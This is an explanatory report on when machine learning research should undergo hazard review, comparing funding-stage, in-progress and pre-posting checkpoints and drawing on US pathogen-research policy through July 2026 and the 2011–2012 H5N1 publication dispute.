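# When to review machine learning research for hazards: at the proposal, during the work, or before publication

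## What is a hazard review, and how does a machine learning result become public?

A hazard review is an assessment of whether research, or its release, could help someone cause serious harm. It differs from peer review, in which other specialists judge whether the work is sound and worth publishing, because sound work can also be dangerous. The practice is most familiar from the life sciences, where an experiment on a pathogen may help both a vaccine maker and someone planning an attack. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) describes how, in 2014, journal editors, authors and branches of the US government conferred over two manuscripts on the gene sequences of a new botulinum toxin. Both manuscripts were redacted as a result.

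Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, produces results that raise the same worry. Researchers in the field usually post their papers online before any outside reviewer has read them, so a review by the journal or conference starts after the result is public. Reviewers could instead look at the research plan, the work in progress or the finished draft, though what they can learn and still change differs a good deal between these stages.

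A hazard review has force only if it happens at a checkpoint, a fixed point in the research cycle that work may not pass until somebody has reviewed it. Institutional review boards run the best-known checkpoint. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) notes that researchers in biomedicine and the behavioural sciences have to submit their proposals to such a board, which assesses the risk to human subjects. A colleague who reads a draft and voices a worry has also carried out a kind of hazard review, but without a checkpoint the researchers can still post the draft immediately.

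Reviewers often look for an information hazard, meaning knowledge that can itself enable harm. Smith and Sandbrink give the example of an openly shared machine learning model for engineering TEM-1 β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria against penicillins and related antibiotics. In theory, anyone with a computer can use the model to generate variants that outperform the natural enzyme. If the method carries over to other proteins, as its developers claim, it might also help people design resistance to last-resort drugs. The hazard lies in the method, code and trained model, which people can easily copy, so it can spread without any pathogen leaving a laboratory.

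### From idea to release

A machine learning project typically follows the steps below. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, in this field usually on arXiv, a free online archive. Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without asking its maker.

| Step | Who controls it | What exists afterwards |
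|---|---|---|
| Idea | The researcher, a supervisor or a team lead | A question and a rough plan, often unwritten |
| Grant or computing allocation | A funder, a university computing committee or a company manager | A commitment of money, staff or processor time |
| Experiments | The project team, on its own, its employer's or rented machines | Code, trained models and measurements |
| Draft | The authors, and at some companies an internal approver | A complete but private paper |
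| Preprint | The authors, subject to the server's moderation | A public paper |
| Conference review | Programme chairs and volunteer reviewers | A decision to accept or reject |
| Release of code | The authors or their employer | Programs that strangers can run and alter |
| Release of weights | Whoever holds the file, often a company | Copies of the trained model in other hands |

Outsiders have little formal say in most of this process. A team that applies for a grant, or for time on a shared national computer, must submit a plan for outsiders to read. A company that funds its own research doesn't have to, nor does a student with one rented processor. After that, the work stays with the researchers and their employer until the preprint. Some employers review research before releasing it. Google stated in 2019, as quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, that it does not release its research without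 first reviewing the potential for abuse.

The order of the last few rows varies. Authors may upload code with the preprint, after the conference, or never, and few researchers always publish a fully runnable system. Whittlestone and Ovadya treat any release as a choice of what to release, when, and to whom. Their best-known example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced in February 2019 while withholding the full version over "concerns about malicious applications". With its successor, GPT-3, OpenAI at first limited access while it assessed the risks. Smith and Sandbrink describe how users reached the model through an interface on the company's servers, where OpenAI continued to restrict what they could do. A hazard review therefore has several releases to consider, and a reviewer may reasonably approve the paper but object to releasing the model's weights.

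In biology, "pre-publication review" has usually meant review before a paper appears in a journal. Such a review held up two papers on H5N1 influenza for months in 2011 and 2012. Smith and Sandbrink warn that preprints may remove the gatekeeper role that journals could play, in biology as elsewhere, because authors can choose a server that does not screen. Machine learning results normally come out as preprints, so a review before journal publication would do little to contain a hazard. The review has to come before the preprint and before any earlier upload of code or weights, so "pre-posting review" is a clearer name for it.

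Only the authors and their institution hold the draft at that moment, so for the most part only they could carry out such a review. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked how far they agreed that research institutions, including firms, governments and universities, should practise pre-publication review. The statement did not mention journals or conferences.

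### How fast the cycle runs

There is little evidence for the claim, often made in the field, that a project goes from idea to arXiv in weeks. Nobody seems to have surveyed machine learning authors about how long their projects took from first idea to posting, and the available substitutes measure something else.

arXiv's own records are the obvious place to look. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) used the submission histories of AI preprints from 1993 to 2019, which log every version to the second, to measure the speed of the field. But a submission history starts when the authors upload their first version. It can tell how soon they revised a paper, and nothing about how long they had worked on it.

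The closest thing to a duration survey covers a related kind of work. For *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers estimated how long people would take to search sensor data for measurable signs of disease and write up the result by hand, as an AI system had done. The median of 34 responses was 40 person-days, with a range of 5 to 90. Forty person-days is eight working weeks for one person, or at least two weeks for a team of four. Writing the paper accounted for 7.8 days on average, the largest single item. These are guesses about one type of data analysis, made by people who were looking at the AI system's output at the time, and they measure effort rather than calendar time.

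Other figures cover only part of the cycle or an extreme case. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers in natural language processing (the part of machine learning that deals with human language) took an average of 5.5 hours to write up a research idea in about 900 words. That excludes the time needed to turn the idea into results. *On the records* (2017) sets out the rules of an experiment in which a group of postdoctoral researchers would choose a new idea on a Monday afternoon and submit a manuscript to arXiv within 72 hours. This is an anecdote about a deliberate sprint, and it is not specific to machine learning.

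There is also some evidence that "weeks" is too short. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with the researchers behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and describe those researchers' own effort as months long. Two papers are weak evidence about the average, but weeks seem plausible for a small project, and a paper aimed at a leading conference probably takes months.

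Machine learning differs from biology more in how long publication takes than in how long the research takes. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) includes a survey in which experts broke a project's timeline into stages. One respondent attributed a quarter of the total time to the publication process, and another about 7%. In machine learning, the equivalent step is uploading the paper to arXiv, which usually takes days. A reviewer has time to think while the project is running, but once the draft is finished, there is no pause for review unless somebody creates one.

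### What AI agents do to the pace

AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of steps on a computer with little supervision, could shorten the working stages as well. The largest demonstration so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro "thinking", according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) relays the company's account that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

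OpenAI put the 722 manuscripts in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so a hazard review at arXiv or at a conference would have missed all of them.

The checking came after publication. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites the news site Retraction Watch. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step, and that OpenAI itself calls the manuscripts raw research data. Checking after publication is tolerable for errors, because a withdrawn proof does no further damage once readers know it is wrong, but a dangerous method still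 works after the paper is withdrawn. Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but not whether somebody could misuse the result.

The number of documents is a separate difficulty. The reviewers in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* spent an average of 32 minutes on each 900-word idea. At that rate, one person would need about 385 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, to review 722 documents, and a mathematical manuscript is much harder to read than one of these ideas.

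The three-hour figure should not be applied to machine learning, because mathematics needs no training runs or data collection and the figure measures computing, not elapsed time. Mint reports that OpenAI's model needed about 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The Free Press Journal notes that the claims about the 722 manuscripts are OpenAI's own and that nobody had independently verified them at the time of release.

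Producing results quickly did not force OpenAI to release them quickly. The company said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but it did not publish the manuscripts until October, after consulting an outside advisory group on how to present them. A hazard review could have taken place in that interval. However, Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly.

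Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on machine learning research itself. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of the two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agent had six days, \$3,000 of model usage, rented processors and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

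The agents did far better at the engineering than at the science. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a readable rewrite. But the agents lacked judgment. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both used less than half of their usage budgets and answered criticism by adding caveats. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, except that this agent used its whole budget in just over two days.

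The study is small, with five runs on two questions, and two of those runs were pilots. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions using their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, so the verdict on Opus 4.8 may not last.

For hazard review, the split between engineering and judgment matters more than the rejections. Peer reviewers reject papers for weak evidence or unoriginal questions, but a working tool described in such a paper could still be dangerous. If agents can already do the engineering unaided, the middle of a project, when an unexpected and dangerous result would first appear, may shrink from months to days, with nobody reading the output as it arrives. A review held on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter, could then miss an agent-run project entirely. This is an inference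 from two case studies in which nothing dangerous was at stake.

### Coverage, recognition and leverage

To compare one checkpoint with another it helps to have a common yardstick:

share of hazards caught = coverage × recognition × leverage

Coverage is the share of hazardous projects that pass through the checkpoint. Recognition is the chance that reviewers notice the hazard in a project they see. Leverage is the chance that a hazard, once noticed, can still be prevented or reduced. In probability notation, their product is P(seen) × P(noticed | seen) × P(still changeable | seen and noticed), where the bar means "given that".

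Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 hazardous projects. Forty pass through a checkpoint at the funding stage, reviewers notice the hazard in ten of those, and nine of the ten can still change course. The share caught is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.90, or 9%. If the checkpoint is at a conference instead, 70 projects pass through, reviewers notice the hazard in 49, and they can still do something useful about roughly five. The share caught is then 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.10, or about 5%. Because the three factors multiply, the result can never exceed the smallest of them. In this example, better reviewers could not raise the conference checkpoint's share above 10%, even if every project passed through it and they noticed every hazard.

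The conditions in the notation matter in practice because recognition measured on teams that volunteer for review may not hold for teams that a new rule compels to take part. Those teams may describe their work less frankly, so raising coverage can lower recognition. The yardstick counts every hazard as equally serious and a partial reduction as a full success. It also ignores the burden of delaying harmless projects, which are surely the great majority.

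Reviewers tend to be better able to recognise a hazard as a project advances, because they have more to go on. A plan states only what the team hopes to find. Whittlestone and Ovadya favour assessing risk at the outset but concede that this is hard in AI, where much research develops very general capabilities that people can later use for many purposes. Smith and Sandbrink see a similar problem in biology, where the worrying work is often exploratory and its aims and methods can't be properly defined in advance. In the β-lactamase case, a plan could have named the enzyme, but only the experiments could show whether the method worked and how far it might carry over to other proteins. There are exceptions at both ends of a project. A proposal to build something plainly dangerous is recognisable immediately, and authors who have come to see a problem can write a draft that hides it.

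A team has fewer ways to reduce a hazard as the work proceeds. Before the work starts, it can choose another question or test case and lose almost nothing. Halfway through, it can still stop, but several people already know the findings and the files exist. Once the draft is finished, the team can only cut details, delay publication, or restrict who receives the code and weights. By then its members have worked on the paper for months and may need it for a job application. Smith and Sandbrink therefore suggest that addressing risks early may work better than suppressing dangerous insights once the research is done.

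Reviewers lose the most leverage when something is released, and they lose it separately for each thing released. Once a preprint is online, other people have copies of the method, and nobody can recall them. Posting the preprint does not release the model's weights, however. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model, it could no longer control what other laboratories had learned from the announcement, but it still had full control over whether to release the model.

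## At which stages does life-sciences oversight act?

In the United States, research on dangerous pathogens is reviewed for hazards mostly before an experiment begins, when scientists apply for federal money. The government has issued five sets of rules since 2012, all of which work through federal funding. Some also give scientists duties during the work. None requires a journal to hold a paper for review, although a dispute over publishing the two H5N1 papers prompted the first set.

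### The rules from 2012 to 2024

The 2012 policy made federal agencies search their own portfolios, including projects they were only considering, for dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-sciences research whose results somebody could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The search covered experiments with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that the government had checked a few hundred projects on the listed pathogens and found a handful that met the criteria for special attention. Judging by these rough numbers, even reviewers who look only at the most dangerous pathogens have to read dozens of unproblematic projects for each one they flag.

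A second part of the policy, released in September 2014, extended the rules to universities and other research organisations. Federally funded scientists had to tell their employer if a project raised concerns. The employer then had to evaluate the project and notify the government if it agreed, or risk losing federal money. According to Medical Xpress, Andrew Hebbeler of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) reasoned that scientists know their own research best and that new concerns may arise after the government's review. Oversight now covered work in progress, but only through what the scientists themselves reported. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* dates the draft to February 2013. The final text followed nineteen months later, and the rules took effect a year after that.

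The next document, in 2017, returned to the funding decision, recommending that departments review projects before paying for them. It covered a narrower class of experiments, those likely to produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the document as extending oversight to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a microbe so that it gains or strengthens some property.

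In May 2024 the government combined these strands in one policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, told grant recipients to assess their work at the proposal stage and continuously until it ended. COGR, an association of research universities, expected that university committees would have to evaluate substantially more protocols.

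The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for officials to revise or replace it. Gillum and colleagues treat the policy as rescinded from that point. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, and NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told scientists in June that the agency was terminating or suspending such projects. Some teams therefore lost their funding mid-experiment, before the government had issued a full policy defining dangerous gain-of-function research.

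### The steps of the July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) supersedes all four earlier documents. OSTP approved it on 20 July, and the government released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which it defines by seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, making it resistant to useful drugs, changing the range of hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. Research counts as DGOF if it seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving such an outcome, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that "could potentially" lead to the same outcomes and consequences is potential DGOF research, which agencies may fund after an independent review.

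The older DURC rules depended on a list of pathogens, so an administrator could check a proposal against it in minutes. The new definitions apply to any biological agent and depend on what the experiment might do to it. This should bring dangerous experiments on unlisted microbes under the rules, but it makes covered experiments harder to recognize because somebody has to predict the result. An experiment has "the potential" for an outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

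| Stage | Who acts | Required step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project | Decide whether the plan meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing | Before the application goes in |
| Before submission, if the plan may meet a definition | Investigator and the institution's review committee | Initial risk-benefit analysis | Before the application goes in |
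| While an agency considers funding a potential DGOF project | Investigator and committee | Full risk-benefit assessment and risk mitigation plan | Before the independent review |
| Independent review | A single federal review body | Recommendation to the funding agency | 90 days from receipt of the materials where practicable, 30 if expedited |
| After the award of a reviewed project | The institution's committee | Fresh evaluation of the project and its mitigation plan | At least once a year |
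| At any time, if work may have become DGOF research | Investigator | Halt, then notify the institution and the agency | Halt immediately, notify within 24 hours |

Everything after the first row depends on the investigator's judgment. If the investigator answers "no", the application goes forward without a risk-benefit analysis, and the independent body would not normally see the plan. To guard against wrong answers, the policy requires a designated official at the institution to certify every application and the funding agency to look for cases that the applicant missed. The independent body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. An audit of that size could discourage careless or dishonest answers, but it would still leave at least three quarters of negative attestations to the applicant, the institution and the agency.

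If the answer is "yes" or "perhaps", the institution's committee joins the review. It must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The committee and the investigator write a mitigation plan, which must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place, rather than only make the dangerous version safer. Review before the work can have high leverage here because changing a planned experiment wastes no results.

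The 90 days begin when the independent body receives its materials, so they don't include the time needed to prepare them. An agency can ask for an expedited review if the expected benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. Biologists who apply for grants are used to waiting months for an answer, but in machine learning a 90-day review could last longer than a small project.

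### Duties while the work is under way

The policy also covers hazards that nobody foresaw in the proposal. If a project that never went to independent review begins to look like potential DGOF research, the investigator should halt it, write the initial risk-benefit analysis with the committee, and inform the funding agency. A project that has passed independent review should stop if its risk rises. The 24-hour limit applies only when work may have entered the prohibited category.

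Here too, the investigator has to notice the hazard first. The compulsory yearly evaluation applies only to projects that the independent body has reviewed, so for the great majority of projects, no outsider has to look again before the work is finished. The government tries to make up for this with penalties. A scientist or institution that fails to "recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. As the text is worded, someone who honestly missed the hazard could face the same penalty as someone who hid it. That gives investigators a good reason to report doubtful cases, and perhaps an equally good reason to avoid the subject.

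Biologists also work under separate safety rules. Wolinetz (2024), in testimony to the US Senate, distinguished biosafety, which protects people from pathogens, from biosecurity, which keeps pathogens away from people who might misuse them. Institutional biosafety committees handle biosafety. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft open for comment until 19 October 2026, proposes to strengthen these committees and to extend the rules they apply from recombinant and synthetic genetic material to all biohazards. The committees exist mainly to prevent infections and escapes, though they may well notice a misuse hazard.

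### What happens at publication

The rules become much weaker once a manuscript exists. Publication outlets "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential DGOF research, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Authors have a firm duty only if the outlet advises them to identify such research in their cover letter, in which case they must describe the precautions they took, any information restrictions attached to their funding, and the status of the institution's review. Editors don't have to ask authors to identify it, and outlets that do nothing face no deadline or penalty.

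The policy does not mention preprints. "Publication outlet" might include a preprint server, but the policy does not define the term, and its passage about manuscripts refers to journals. A biologist who posts a paper on a server with no screening questions would not trigger the cover-letter duty.

The government can still influence publication through the grant. A mitigation plan may include notifying journal publishers before submitting a manuscript, as well as other limits on sharing information, and the funding agency can make the plan a condition of the award. The scientist then agrees to restrictions on the paper before there are any results to publish. Institutions that receive federal funds must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, a duty that applies before a paper reaches an editor. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life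 Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal health preparedness office, ASPR, describes the policy as not intended to impede researchers' ability to publish.

### Why funding is the point of control

A funding agency can refuse a grant without showing that the proposed research is illegal. It also has what a reviewer needs: a written plan, a named person responsible for the work, and an applicant who wants funding. Some universities have taken the same approach to AI by making internal grants depend on an ethics review. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping dangerous research regardless of who funds it would require new legislation.

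The government can also use the grant to enforce its conditions later. Within 180 days, agencies should state in every life-sciences award that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements. A false attestation could therefore become a legal matter as well as a breach of research rules. There is also a political reason to act at the grant stage. In a joint statement with the Department of Education, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) presents the policy as a promise that taxpayers' money will never support dangerous gain-of-function research.

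The rules only partly cover privately funded research. An institution that receives any federal life-sciences funding must compare all its life-sciences research with the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF work to its main federal funder once a year. It does not have to stop that work. A company with no federal funding does not have to stop or report such work. The government "strongly encourages" such a company to adopt equivalent procedures and warns that failure to do so may affect its eligibility for future grants and contracts, but the warning is unlikely to matter to a company that wants neither.

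Gillum and colleagues describe a two-day workshop in October 2024 where 45 biosafety officers, compliance professionals and researchers discussed how they would apply the 2024 policy, which had the same limit. Participants worried that this limit would make oversight uneven and that research might move to places with fewer rules, at home or abroad. The organisers invited participants through professional networks, so the workshop shows what worried experienced practitioners but doesn't measure how often research would move. The 2026 policy promises a working group to explore measures for private research.

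### The exemption for computational work

The other gap matters more for machine learning. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and software and using them to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. This exception covers research in a country of concern, and research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. If a proposal includes plans to make or modify a computer-designed agent, and the result would meet one of the definitions, the policy applies as usual.

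Training the β-lactamase model described earlier and posting it online would be computational work, so the ban would not apply. Putting one of its improved enzymes into a bacterium, making it resistant to a useful drug, could bring the project under the definitions. Drawing the line at laboratory work is sensible for pathogen experiments, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But if the hazard is a model that anyone can download, oversight that starts with a laboratory experiment comes after the model has been released.

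It is less clear whether the exemption also excuses computational scientists from the paperwork. The policy counts bioinformatics as life-sciences research, and its attestation rule applies to every investigator who seeks federal life-sciences funding. Someone with a federal grant for a protein-design model may therefore have to attest that the project is not DGOF research, even though the ban would not apply to it. The policy does not cover machine learning research unrelated to biology.

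Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes a planned interagency group that OSTP will convene to monitor developments involving both AI and biology. The policy gives the group no power to review projects.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA could catch some of what this leaves out, because anyone who wants to make an agent they have designed usually needs material from a supplier, whoever funds the work. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. By November the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a headline in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Screening takes place after an agent is designed on a computer and before it is made in a laboratory, so it does not control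 the release of models.

### What was in place by December 2026

Most of these steps may not have been put into practice by the end of 2026. Counting from 20 July, the government had until 18 October to set up the independent review body and until 17 November to publish agency guidance. News coverage from October and November gives no sign of either. In a round-up dated 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) described the July text but mentioned neither a functioning review body nor any guidance. This is weak evidence of a missed deadline, since an agency can form a committee or post a notice without press coverage.

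The dates are somewhat unclear. The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, while a later section gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice that accompanied the release, uses the shorter limit. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an update from a federation of scientific societies, Cobb (2026) counts from the release on 28 July, which would move the two deadlines to 26 October and 25 November.

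Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to appoint their committees and contact officials. If the guidance had arrived on 17 November, they would have had 60 days to act on it. The 2025 suspensions continue in the meantime. Under NIH's notice, flagged projects stay on hold until the agencies have published their guidance and the review mechanisms exist, so a delay in setting up the checkpoint also delays the research. No record exists yet of how many hazards the new system catches or how long a review takes.

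### The dispute over the policy

The government argues that the old system was weak and complicated. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, promised "clear, enforceable safeguards" in the HHS press release, which describes a system for managing the highest-risk research before the government awards any public money. Bhattacharya (2026), the NIH director, stresses in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy is the first explicit federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He also wants scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, whether or not it falls into a high-risk category.

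Several scientists find the new policy unclear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen experiments, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that implementation could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". He had been much happier with the 2024 policy, which he gave an A minus and called clearer and more specific than the older guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the new policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

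Lipsitch liked the 2024 policy, but participants in the workshop run by Gillum and colleagues called its language nebulous and worried that two institutions would read the same rules differently. The 2026 policy leaves at least as much to judgment. Its text does not define the boundary between "could potentially result in" and "substantial risk", which determines whether a project goes to independent review or becomes ineligible for federal funding. Agency guidance may clarify the boundary, but on the July text alone the complaint about vagueness seems justified.

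The American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban itself. In a statement reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society warns that shutting down broadly defined categories of research will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, prefers investment in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) found similar views among infection specialists. One of them, Brenna Doran, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill, while Vangie Dennis, a consultant on surgical care, was more supportive.

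Segal's proposal would move the main effort from the funding decision to the laboratory. Better facilities and training would reduce the risk of accidents, a large part of the case against gain-of-function research, but would do much less to prevent misuse of the published results.

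## What did review at publication achieve in the H5N1 case?

Review delayed two bird flu papers by a few months in 2011 and 2012 and made them clearer, but both journals eventually printed the details that the reviewers had first wanted to withhold. The H5N1 strain of influenza devastates poultry and rarely infects people. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports 577 confirmed human cases up to January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The true death rate is disputed because the count misses sick people who never saw a doctor. The virus hardly ever spread from person to person, and scientists disagreed about whether it could acquire that ability.

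Two teams made versions of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Ron Fouchier's team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered H5N1. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, put an H5N1 gene into the H1N1 virus behind the 2009 pandemic. According to an article from Kawaoka's university, *After epic debate, avian flu research sees light of day* (Devitt, 2012), the hybrid caused less severe disease than the pandemic virus, and both a vaccine and the drug Tamiflu worked against it.

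### From submission to publication

The teams submitted their papers around August 2011, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. Fouchier and colleagues say only that they submitted theirs around the time of a conference in Malta that September, where Fouchier presented the results but not every detail. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the experiment "stupid" and its result "very bad news", and that the press seized on the story.

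*Science* ran its own biosecurity review, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert panel, to assess both manuscripts. The board evaluated them during October, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. On 20 December NIH, which had funded both projects, announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The NIH statement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), describes the advice as non-binding. Board members later wrote that the recommendation was unanimous and the first of its kind in the life sciences.

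Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that the journals and authors agreed to withhold details, though no law required them to. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for sharing those details with scientists who needed them for their work. In January, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also agreed to a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They eventually extended the pause to a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

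A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February produced the opposite recommendation. Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the NSABB to review revised versions of both papers. The board met on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

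The dates below come mainly from a timeline in the same National Academies volume.

| Date | Event | Days since the December advice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2011 | NIH announces the advice to withhold details | 0 |
| 20 January 2012 | Researchers announce their pause | 31 |
| 30 March 2012 | The board recommends publishing both papers | 101 |
| 2 May 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper | 134 |
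| 22 June 2012 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper | 185 |

Kawaoka's paper appeared about eight months after the end of August 2011, and Fouchier's just under ten months after. Hazard review did not cause all of that time, because ordinary peer review also takes months. The journals had planned to publish redacted versions in March 2012, which may be a better date from which to measure the delay. Kawaoka's full paper came out one to two months later than that, and Fouchier's about three months later.

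### What reviewers had checked before the experiments

Fouchier's project had gone through several reviews before anyone wrote a manuscript. His team applied for an NIH research contract after a call for proposals in 2005, and NIH awarded it with the help of outside reviewers. In 2007 the Dutch environment ministry issued a permit to work with "aerosol-transmissible H5N1 virus", after its advisers on genetic modification judged the risk to people and the environment negligible under the proposed conditions. US inspectors visited the laboratory in February 2011 and found no shortcomings.

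The Dutch review and the inspections dealt with whether the team could do the work safely. Nothing in Fouchier and colleagues' account suggests that anyone at the funding stage formally assessed whether others could misuse the results. They describe whether to publish the details as the "next question", which they took up after deciding that the research was important and safe to do.

US rules did not require a misuse review at that stage. Ken Berns, an NSABB member, told Holtcamp that the policy of March 2012 acted on a recommendation the board had made six years earlier. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that two British research councils and the Wellcome Trust had already adopted procedures in 2005 for grant applications with a potential for misuse, although the public learned little about how these worked.

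The Dutch permit matters because it listed the worrying product in 2007, four years before the papers existed. Nobody could have said then which mutations would make the virus airborne, but the reviewers knew what the team was trying to make.

### Why the board changed its advice

The board reversed its stance partly because some members had misread Fouchier's first manuscript. It focused on how the virus spread, and they believed that the airborne strain was as lethal as wild H5N1. The revised version made clear that the strain did not kill the ferrets it infected. *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* (Yong, 2012) quotes Fouchier as saying that the original included this information, though less explicitly. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, suspected that the members would have voted against the papers again if they had come back unchanged.

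The public believed the same thing until March. Fouchier said he hadn't felt free to discuss the details while *Science* and then the NSABB were reviewing the paper, so the confidentiality of the review helped prolong the mistake.

The board also had new evidence, some of it still confidential, about how the virus was evolving in the wild. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. The mutation data might help health officials spot dangerous strains in animals and choose vaccines. The majority also feared that withholding the data would make other countries less willing to cooperate with the United States in preparing for a pandemic.

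The December advice depended on a secure way to send the missing details to scientists who needed them, and the government didn't have one. Berns told Holtcamp that officials "couldn't make redaction work", because no good international mechanism existed and no agency would take on the job. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* adds that a 1985 US directive allowed only open publication or classification for fundamental research, and that classifying these papers was impractical because the teams had worked in unclassified laboratories.

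Keim was also more comfortable releasing the two papers because the government had issued its first policy on dual-use research on 29 March, the day the board's meeting began. He had always worried most about the next experiment, and he expected the policy to catch dangerous projects earlier.

### The case for and against the reversal

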